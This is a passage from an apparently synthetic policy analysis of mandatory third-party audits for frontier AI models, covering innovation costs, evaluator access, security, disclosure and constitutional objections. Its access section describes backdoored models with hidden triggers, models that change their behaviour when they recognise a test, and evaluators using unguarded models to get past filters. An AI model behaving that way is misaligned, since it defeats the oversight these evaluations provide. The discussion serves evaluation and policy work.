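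| They help foreign rivals | Foreign products that gain ground while domestic ones wait |
| They multiply into conflicting state rules | Duties that a single audit cannot satisfy |

The administration objects to mandatory requirements, especially from states, but not to outside auditors, since Trump signed the White House Accord that calls for them. Under the December order, a Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws, and states with "onerous" ones lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the White House told a Utah senator in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill would mainly have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, which is a lighter burden than an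 audit.

### French firms that stay below 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines what happens when French companies approach 50 employees. At that size, a company must set up a health and safety committee and fund a works council with at least 0.3% of its payroll, among other duties. The sample covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank.

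The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. Firms of that size might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at what firms did when foreign demand for their products rose. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it. Aghion and colleagues estimate, from a model fitted to these data, that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and cut innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

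All of the loss was in incremental inventions. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway seems to prefer an invention big enough to take it well past. This offers only limited reassurance to people who care mainly about breakthroughs, because an earlier comparison of countries, which Aghion and colleagues cite, found that strict labour laws reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation.

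AI laws also have size thresholds. The Illinois audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a developer just over that line has a 10% profit margin, or about $50 million in profit. If the audit costs $500,000 and related costs follow the Sarbanes-Oxley pattern, adding another $1.2 million, the total is 3.4% of its profit, slightly more than the burden in France. For a developer with $60 billion in revenue and the same margin, the same total is about 0.03% of profit.

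Few developers would stay small to avoid such a bill. At a 10% margin, $17 million of extra revenue would pay for it, so only a company that expected to stop growing almost immediately after crossing the threshold would gain by staying below it. The French rules also cost more as a firm adds staff, which discourages growth well beyond 50 employees, while the cost of an audit rises much more slowly than revenue. The study therefore gives some support to worries about developers near a threshold, but hardly any to the claim that audits would slow research at the largest developers.

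### Apps that disappeared after a privacy law

Critics can cite research that found much larger losses from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps.

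Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and began its first large purge of outdated ones in 2018. On one day that March, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store had no similar drop that year, although the GDPR applied there too. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes as an explanation and thought the dates didn't fit, but the Oxford researchers say Janßen's team overlooked this purge.

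The comparison with Apple does little to settle which explanation is right. Apple charges developers $99 a year, so fewer abandoned apps had built up in its store, and we would expect a smaller fall there under either explanation. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Google's purge can't explain those answers. The GDPR probably deterred some apps, but the estimate of a third is unreliable.

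In any case, the law differs greatly from an evaluation mandate. It applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, and it reduced what many of them could earn from advertising. A compliance audit of a few very large developers would not apply to hobbyists or reduce advertising revenue. The finding that success is unpredictable is more relevant. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before its R1 model made it famous in January 2025, and a mandate that deterred dozens of small laboratories might deter the next one that would have succeeded unexpectedly.

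### Waiting for approval of medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that approval took 34% (7.2 months) longer for the first device of each new kind than for the devices that followed it. She estimates the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

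The delays arose mainly because neither officials nor companies knew what evidence would be enough, not because the technology was unfamiliar. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that some implantable defibrillators, given a new product code from 1998 onwards because they had been modified, still took longer to approve even though the FDA had evaluated defibrillators for years. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delays may also have discouraged financially constrained firms from going first, as their share was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

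This research applies much better to Senator Cantwell's proposal to keep models off the market until an auditor approves them than to a yearly audit. A frontier model is often the first to have some new ability, and evaluators have few agreed procedures for testing it. Its developer would wait while they worked out a method, and rivals' models would then be evaluated more quickly. Device makers face a related problem with patents. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that patent terms run from the filing date, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell under protection. An AI developer's lead over its competitors similarly shrinks during the wait, and seven months could eliminate a narrow lead. A regulator that wanted approval before release could reduce the harm by publishing its test procedures well in advance.

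Rogers (2023) compared types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. Companies developed more and better technology in the deregulated types. The gains were largest among small and inexperienced firms. In a later version of the paper, Rogers found that severe adverse events did not increase, and that they fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced greater liability.

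Rogers's results are some of the critics' best evidence, because innovation rose with no visible loss of safety. He thinks that product standards and the threat of lawsuits took the place of review before sale. Neither would work as well for catastrophic risks from AI, since there are few agreed standards and no developer could pay for the damage from the worst disasters. His results still support lighter checks on models whose risks evaluators already understand well.

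### Incumbents, small developers and open models

A mandate is more likely to protect incumbents if it also covers the companies trying to catch up with them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, explains that a company would need the compliance audit only if, over three years, it had earned more than $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on developing AI.

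That excludes the typical start-up, but not every company that competes with OpenAI. A laboratory that earned $60 million a year and spent $333 million a year on development would pay the same $1.7 million as in the Illinois example. This would be nearly 3% of its revenue, a thousand times the share that a company with $60 billion in revenue would pay. But it would be only half a percent of the laboratory's development budget, so the cost would rarely determine whether the laboratory survived.

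These laws will cover more developers over time. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. The Illinois law would require the developers of these models to publish transparency reports, but would not require an audit until a developer's revenue passed $500 million.

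LeCun's complaint about open models is harder to answer with revenue thresholds, because some very large companies release open weights. For these companies, the kind of evaluation matters more than the cost. An auditor can check whether a developer ran its promised tests before release as easily for an open model as for a closed one. But an adequacy assessment might require the developer to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. Such a requirement could end open release of the most capable models without explicitly banning it. Legislators may want that result for models that help people make weapons, but they should decide it openly and not leave it to an evaluator.

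Incumbents could also benefit by shaping the evaluation. A regulator that adopted one company's test methods as the national standard would save that company money and make its rivals rebuild their own tests. King mentions that in 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet goals set by government. The FRONTIER Act's system of licensed evaluators resembles that proposal. Sceptics may distrust the idea because an AI executive helped design it, though such a system would also subject Anthropic to an examination the company could otherwise refuse.

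### Whether foreign rivals would gain

Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery, allow a rare comparison between strict and lenient regulation. American regulators require evidence that a stent is effective as well as safe, while the private bodies that approve stents in Europe check only safety. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, found that European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier.

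American patients had later access and less choice because of the stricter rule. But many of the manufacturers were American, and they launched in Europe first. An AI developer facing a long examination at home might also launch abroad first, which would hurt domestic customers more than the domestic industry.

Trump worries that China will overtake American laboratories, and delayed sales are only part of that concern. A developer can continue its research while it waits for permission to release a model, though it would have less revenue to fund it. An evaluation that also covered internal use, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, could slow the research if the developer had to wait for approval at each stage. But they also want auditors to examine how well a company protects its models from theft. A Chinese laboratory would probably gain more from a stolen model than from a rival's four-week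 wait, so an audit that exposed weak security could help preserve an American lead.

Foreign developers wouldn't necessarily avoid the burden. According to the Mondaq briefing, the Illinois law covers any large developer whose models people in the state can use, though collecting a fine from a company with no American office would be harder. The claim that foreign rivals would gain is therefore plausible for a strict rule that one country applies before release, but weak for a yearly audit.

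### Conflicting state rules

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reports. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of requiring outside audits.

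The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. That count doesn't show how many of the laws conflict. Schruers gives a better example of conflicting requirements from online safety, where some states require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. King warns that if two states made contradictory demands of an AI model, a developer might need a separate product for each state or have to leave one of them.

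The laws on frontier models don't conflict like that so far. The lawyers on Mondaq advise developers that the Californian, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough for one compliance programme to cover all three. Only Illinois requires an audit, so no developer has to satisfy two auditors yet.

This could change soon, as Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress after the November elections, in which Democrats took full control of six more state governments. A developer would pay $5 million a year if ten states each required their own $500,000 audit, but only $500,000 if they all accepted the same report. States could agree to this without Congress. Contradictory standards would be more serious than duplicate fees, particularly if one state wanted auditors to publish what another told them to keep secret.

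Federal legislation could end the variation among state laws, but its supporters disagree about how much state law to override. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, joined 202 other state lawmakers in opposing the freeze, and has said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which most audit proposals address. The FRONTIER Act's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, so some variation would remain.

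### What supporters say evaluation would do for innovation

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to allow "more confident investment in and deployment of frontier AI", especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They have no data from AI showing this, but the research on stents provides some indirect support.

Grennan and Town tracked which stents hospitals used each month between 2004 and 2013. Some stents already on sale in Europe were also going through the larger trials that American regulators required. European doctors used these stents more over time, and usage became steadier, which suggests that doctors were learning from the trials. Neither happened with the other stents. Grennan and Town estimate that Europe would benefit from at least 16 to 17 months of additional testing, even after counting the delays and the products that would never appear.

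Testing was valuable to these doctors because the trials measured how well a stent worked, the researchers published the results, and nobody was systematically recording which stents led to better health in ordinary use. A business can try an AI model on its invoices for a week, and learns little from an audit showing that the developer followed its rules on bioweapons. The stent study therefore supports published evaluations of model reliability, particularly for uses such as medicine where customers can't easily detect errors. It gives almost no support to the claim that compliance audits would speed adoption.

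Soder and Oueslati argue that mandatory assessment would also save small companies from testing the models they build on. Suppose 2,000 small firms would each spend €15,000 testing the same model, a total of €30 million, and a shared evaluation costs €1 million. If it replaced all their tests, they would save €29 million. In practice, each firm would still have to test its own product, because a model that is safe in a warehouse may give dangerous advice in a clinic. If the shared evaluation replaced a third of their testing, they would save €9 million. The argument is sound in principle, but Soder and Oueslati give no figures for what small firms spend on such tests now.

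Soder and Oueslati also expect small model developers to benefit. Large companies can employ their own specialists in cybersecurity or disinformation, while small ones depend on outsiders. A mandate would give evaluators steady demand, so more of them would enter the market and prices would fall. Prices may well fall eventually, but in the first years a mandate would probably raise them, because the largest developers would be bidding for the same few experts. They would exempt a developer that can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. This exemption would relieve the shortage, but it would also give reluctant developers a reason not to search hard for an assessor.

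Some supporters hope that careful developers could use good evaluations to win customers. This would work only if the results differed in a way that customers could see. If every developer passes the same yearly audit, nobody gains an advantage from being much safer than the minimum. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help, since a developer could advertise that it had undergone a deeper examination than its rivals. They also recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. This would create customers who insist on safety without requiring a general mandate. So far, there is no evidence that buyers of AI would reward the safer company.

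### Why OpenAI and Anthropic support audits

Two of the companies that would have to pay for mandatory audits have supported them. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has since backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would have outsiders judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, but the company has not endorsed the whole bill. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which includes regular outside reviews.

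The simplest explanation is that they can easily afford it. Both already invite outside evaluators, so a mandate would add only part of the cost. This is good evidence against the claim that audits would cripple the largest developers, but it isn't evidence about the effect on a laboratory with a hundredth of their revenue. It also doesn't show that they would accept long delays, since neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act makes an audit a condition of release.

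They may also want a single federal rule. In September 2026 Lehane called on Congress to enact mandatory national safety requirements. But OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois law when no federal statute was ready to replace it, so its support doesn't seem to depend on getting rid of state rules. It has said that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are beginning to form a national framework on their own.

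Sacks and other critics suspect a less admirable motive. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as its rivals' costs rise more. Audits would do little to disadvantage Google or Meta, which can afford them as easily as OpenAI can, or start-ups too small for the law to cover. They would cost mid-sized developers more relative to revenue, and would require more changes from companies that have prepared less. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill in May, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three states' laws, so it would have less work to do than a competitor without one.

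That evidence fits an honest motive equally well, because the public would also want a law that makes careless companies do what careful ones already do. The details a company lobbies for reveal more about its motive. A developer trying to hurt its rivals might ask for lower size thresholds, or for tests that only the richest laboratories can run. A developer trying to avoid stricter rules might support a mild audit now, before another accident makes legislators less patient.

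Legislators could test the companies' support by asking them in public whether they would still back the bill if states remained free to go further, as in the November revision, and whether they would back it if a regulator chose their auditors. A company that mainly wants one lenient national rule would have trouble saying yes to either question.

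## Weighing trade secrecy, security and legal objections

A developer that supports audits in principle may still object to what the auditors would see. A model's weights can fit on a portable drive, and a rival who stole them would have a model that took the developer years and huge sums to create. Developers may also argue that a government has no right to inspect their records or make them publish an evaluator's findings. The strength of these objections depends mainly on how much access a mandate requires and who sees the results.

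### What each level of access shows and exposes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about the company's work on it. The table arranges both into four levels.

| Access | What evaluators can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What ordinary users can get the model to do | Nothing new |
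| Private interface with fewer safeguards | What the model might do if its safeguards failed | An unguarded model and ways past its filters |
| Model internals | Whether it has abilities or habits that ordinary questions don't bring out | Design details and, at worst, the weights |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company tested and decided as it claims | Training methods, security arrangements and plans |

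Evaluators who have only the public product can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request lacks the ability or is following its safety training. Request limits may also leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics, and they can't begin testing until the model is released. A private interface solves these problems if it includes a version without safety training. The main new danger is that a dishonest evaluator could use that version to carry out an attack.

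Asking questions is a slow way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every 10,000 attempts at some request. An evaluator who tries 3,000 times has a 26% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If the public made the same request 10 million times, the model would give the instructions about 1,000 times.

Partial access to the internals can help. Some interfaces show the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token, and evaluators can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. However, they have to know which answer to look for, and the same instructions can be worded in many ways. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could also use the probabilities to work out design details such as the model's size.

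With full access, evaluators can examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it to bring out suppressed abilities. They can also search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Questioning the model would reveal a backdoor only if someone happened to type the trigger. But full access also makes it easiest to reconstruct parts of the model, and possibly its weights.

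Records and interviews give evaluators different information. An evaluator with complete access to the weights still could not tell from them that a manager had cancelled a test. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. The statement was easy for OpenAI to provide and disclosed almost nothing, but METR had to take it on trust. An evaluator could check such a statement against full test transcripts, although a transcript of a biology test may contain dangerous information.

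Evaluators also need time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while under the EU Code of Practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

### The case for looking inside the model

Tlaie and Farrell complain that most outside testing amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe, which they compare to doing biology without a microscope. This is a little unfair to tests of agents, in which evaluators also watch what the model does. But a model that recognises a test may change its actions as well as its words. Even then, evaluators might find signs of deception in its internal activity. Methods for examining this activity are new, so their results should supplement ordinary tests rather than override them.

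Charnock and colleagues would match access to how much the model has changed. Questions and answers might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in capability might justify partial access to the internals, and full access might suit a larger jump or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

A limit of this kind is reasonable because evaluators have little new to find in a slightly improved version of a model they know well, and every deep examination takes up the developer's staff time and creates another chance of a leak. However, an update can damage a model's safeguards without making it more capable, and evaluators may need deep access to detect a jump in capability. They could begin every examination through a private interface and ask for deeper access if the results are surprising or the safeguards have changed. Under any such rule, evaluators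 would get the deepest access to the newest and most capable models, whose theft would do the most damage, so security has to improve as access deepens.

### Keeping secrets safe during an evaluation

Evaluators can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of its weights. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and run the evaluators' analyses there, or have the evaluators work on its premises. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but said it was not feasible at the time. OpenAI's six-day investigation with METR and Redwood has since shown that short visits are possible, at least for a few people examining one incident.

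A more ambitious method uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer in which the developer's model and the evaluator's tests can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of this method, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a test can be spoiled if a model trains on it. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without permission. Evaluators can also put distinctive text in their tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

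Other industries use simpler precautions. When one company considers buying a competitor, it often appoints a "clean team" that sees the competitor's secrets but takes no part in business decisions that could exploit them. AI developers could similarly give each evaluator only the material needed for one task, through an account that expires and records everything the evaluator opens.

The FRONTIER Act's text would let a developer stop its compliance auditor from taking notes, copying documents or removing them from the premises. But the security rules a developer sets for an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. Compliance auditors should have the same reporting duty, because a developer could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing document.

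Some risk remains because evaluators remember what they read, and those who work for several developers could carry trade secrets from one to the next along with safety lessons. The added danger may be small when the work stays on the developer's premises. If 300 employees can already reach a model's internals, five evaluators increase the number of people with access by less than 2%. The danger would be larger if evaluators kept sensitive files on their own, less secure computers. A government office that held the full report on every developer would also attract foreign spies, so officials might do better to read the most sensitive parts at the developer's offices and keep no copy.

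### Publishing findings that could help an attacker

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. AISI and OpenAI took much the same approach to the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent. It is a good approach for any fault that a developer can repair.

If no repair is possible, for example because people have already downloaded an open model that can help make a weapon, evaluators could publish their conclusion without the method. They might report that the model gave untrained volunteers substantial help with a stage of the work where most amateurs fail, without naming the pathogen or the stage. An attacker could still learn from this which model to use. But if evaluators published nothing, hospitals, laboratories and legislators would be unaware of a danger they could prepare for, so evaluators should usually publish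 at least the severity of the problem and whether the developer has fixed it.

Developers may be tempted to call an embarrassing finding dangerous so that they can withhold it. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer cut material from an IVO's public report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect such things as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The report would have to describe and justify each cut. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a cut went too far, the Department of Commerce would have 30 days to review it and could read the original in private.

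Journalists and researchers would have no such right to ask for a review. They also couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts the reports, summaries and supporting materials that the department receives. The public would depend on officials to notice an unjustified cut. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that a company's public summary is fair, which would be an inexpensive additional check. A legislature could also make cuts expire, so that a developer had to publish the details of a flaw after fixing it, unless an official agreed that publishing them was still dangerous.

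### The developer's right to answer

Evaluators make mistakes. They might report that 40% of attacks got past a model's safeguards after testing a filter that the developer had already replaced. The developer might then lose customers before anyone noticed a correction.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The final record would include the company's objections and explain how the auditors dealt with them. OpenAI, by contrast, had a veto over METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

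The FRONTIER Act has no such stage, since the developer would first see the IVO's report when the department did. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it was carrying out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the corrections were adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the bill's rules on assessments give the developer no express right to dispute a finding before then.

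The EU's AI Act gives developers more time to respond when officials plan to act against them. It applies a general rule of EU product law that gives companies at least ten working days to be heard, except in urgent cases. A similar period would suit evaluation reports. The regulator should receive the draft at the same time as the developer, so that it can see whether a serious criticism disappears after the company comments. The bill should keep its 72-hour deadline for referring a warning of imminent catastrophe to the Secretary of Commerce, because such a warning could not wait for this process.

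### Compelled speech

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require the advertisement to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

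The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply this lenient test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had ordered large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories. The court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies state their views on politically charged questions. Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had objected to a requirement that online services write reports on how they might expose children to harmful content. Those reports went to the state rather than the public, so a reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the reports are confidential.

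A compliance audit should be the easiest kind of evaluation to defend, since whether a company ran a test is a matter of fact. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls the Illinois audit relatively modest for a similar reason, noting that safety benchmarks remain contested. An adequacy assessment is harder to defend because the developer may disagree with the auditor's judgement, and both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would make the developer publish the auditor's report itself. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by having the regulator publish the report or by letting the developer attach a reply. Tests for help with weapons would also be easier to defend than tests for political bias.

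The closest ruling on AI concerns a California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) explains that he treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. That reasoning applies less clearly to an audit of catastrophic risks, which matter mostly to people who aren't customers. The ruling was also only preliminary, and California has since asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold it, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

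### Inspection without a warrant

Los Angeles once made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to let police inspect their guest registers on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The city had given owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. AI development would be hard to add to that list today.

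The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a developer that hires its own auditor, as in Illinois, would find it hard to argue that the audit is a government search. But courts can treat private people as the government's agents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. An auditor assigned by a regulator would look more like a government agent. Legislators who follow the evidence from Gujarat and take the choice of auditor away from developers would therefore face somewhat more legal risk.

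Lawmakers could further reduce the legal risk with a small change to the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, a developer that refused an IVO's request for access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The government would have to sue to collect it, but the developer might owe a large sum by the time a judge decided whether the request was reasonable. The bill would come much closer to what *Patel* requires if it let developers ask for a quick ruling and suspended the penalty in the meantime. Scheduled audits with a defined scope are also legally safer than the surprise inspections that Brundage and colleagues propose for their highest level of assurance.

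### Public power in private hands

The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a much more limited private role by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, and a private non-profit estimates how much money the programme needs. The court allowed this partly because the non-profit only advises the commission, which makes the decisions.

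The FRONTIER Act mostly keeps to that division. The department approves an IVO's methods when it grants the licence, and only the Secretary can suspend a model. The bill lets a developer reject recommendations but penalises it for failing to report its response, though the department could write rules making some corrections compulsory. Senator Cantwell's proposal would be more open to legal challenge if a private auditor's refusal were enough to keep a model off the market. Allowing appeals to a public official and barring evaluators with ties to the developer's rivals would reduce that risk. These rulings concern powers that Congress delegates, and state courts apply their own rules to laws like the one in Illinois.

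### Trade secrets and the freedom to do business

American courts treat trade secrets as property, so a government that publishes them may have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found that a pesticide company could claim compensation for federal disclosure of safety data it had submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after Congress changed the rules. A mandate is therefore safer if it states in advance what officials may publish and applies only to information they receive afterwards.

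A developer must also show that it has a secret to protect. In the training-data case, Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty. An audit might involve far more sensitive material than a summary, but the public would see much less of it.

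Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. The courts allow governments to limit this freedom in the public interest if the limits are proportionate. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the EU's highest court upheld a rule requiring a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let competitors show short news extracts and to charge them no more than the cost of providing access.

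The Digital Services Act is a closer comparison, because it requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit. Tlaie and Farrell point out that these auditors can see source code. In November 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected Amazon's challenge to its inclusion among these platforms. The court accepted that the platforms' extra duties interfere with the freedom to do business and can be expensive, but found that the risks such platforms pose justify them. Similar reasoning could support an AI mandate limited to the riskiest models, but a mandate that covered every small developer would be harder to defend.

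EU trade-secret law is unlikely to prevent an audit either. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 permits disclosures that EU or national law requires, and the AI Act obliges officials and others who help apply it to keep trade secrets confidential. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after a credit check, the EU's highest court ruled that a company could not simply declare its method secret. It had to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the competing interests. A mandate that sent secrets to a few evaluators bound by confidentiality would fit this approach much better than one that published them.

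### Lawsuits so far

There is no known lawsuit against the Illinois audit requirement yet. This is only weak evidence that the requirement is constitutional, because the first audits are more than a year away and OpenAI, an obvious potential challenger, endorsed the law. The law firm Akerman expects constitutional challenges and thinks that states may have little room left to regulate generative AI if one succeeds.

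A lawsuit can also influence a law without a final ruling. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which would have made companies assess whether AI systems discriminated in decisions such as hiring. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause, and that the court suspended enforcement on April 27. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one less than three weeks later. A legislature that expects such a suit can put the duties to undergo an audit, grant access and publish the report in separate sections, and state that each should remain in force if a court strikes down another. A successful free-speech challenge might then end the developer's duty to publish but leave the audit requirement in place.

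## Setting a requirement in proportion to the risk

Even a mandate that could survive every court challenge might require too much of some developers and too little of others. EU law has a formal test for avoiding this, called proportionality. The FRONTIER Act would apply a different test, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Suitability, necessity and balance

An EU measure must meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning that it consistently serves a legitimate aim. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less restrictive would work equally well. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies these conditions to the model tests that the AI Act requires of developers.

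Half of the 22 authors work for the European Commission, including nine at the AI Office, which supervises these developers. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says the paper does not represent the Office's views. The paper is still a useful guide to how some of the people who apply the Act think about it.

An evaluation is suitable, in their account, if it provides enough information about a risk. They look for four qualities:

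- A realistic test includes the obstacles that an attacker would meet, such as incomplete information.
- A sensitive test can tell a slightly better model from a slightly worse one. AISI's Zero Energy no longer does this for models that break in every time.
- A specific test measures an ability that matters to a particular kind of harm.
- A rigorous test follows the standards of measurement science, so its results are valid and reliable.

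To decide whether an evaluation is necessary, a regulator has to compare it with the alternatives. If another evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome, the regulator should require that one instead. An evaluation's burden includes the cost of designing and running it, and how far it intrudes on the developer's business, model and users.

| Test of hacking ability | Chance of revealing a dangerous ability | Cost |
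|---|---|---|
| Written quiz | 10% | $20,000 |
| Guided exercise | 40% | $200,000 |
| Well-designed simulation | 70% | $2 million |
| Poorly designed simulation | 65% | $3 million |

If the regulator thinks a test needs at least a 30% chance of revealing the ability, the quiz is unsuitable. The poorly designed simulation is unnecessary because the other simulation is more likely to reveal the ability and costs less. That leaves the guided exercise and the better simulation. The simulation costs $1.8 million more and raises the chance of revealing the ability by 30 percentage points. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a new frontier model but excessive for a minor update.

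Real evaluations are harder to rank because one may be more realistic and another more statistically reliable. Mougan and colleagues accept that someone has to judge which difference matters. They leave the question of how much information is enough to further research. The test therefore requires a regulator to explain its choice, but rarely determines what that choice should be.

The paper also leaves open who should run the evaluation. To justify requiring an outside evaluator, a legislature would also have to compare outside evaluation with having the developer's own staff run the same test. Outsiders would add little to a routine test with an obvious result, but more where the testers' judgement affects the result and a bad result would stop a profitable release.

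### Starting with the cheapest informative test

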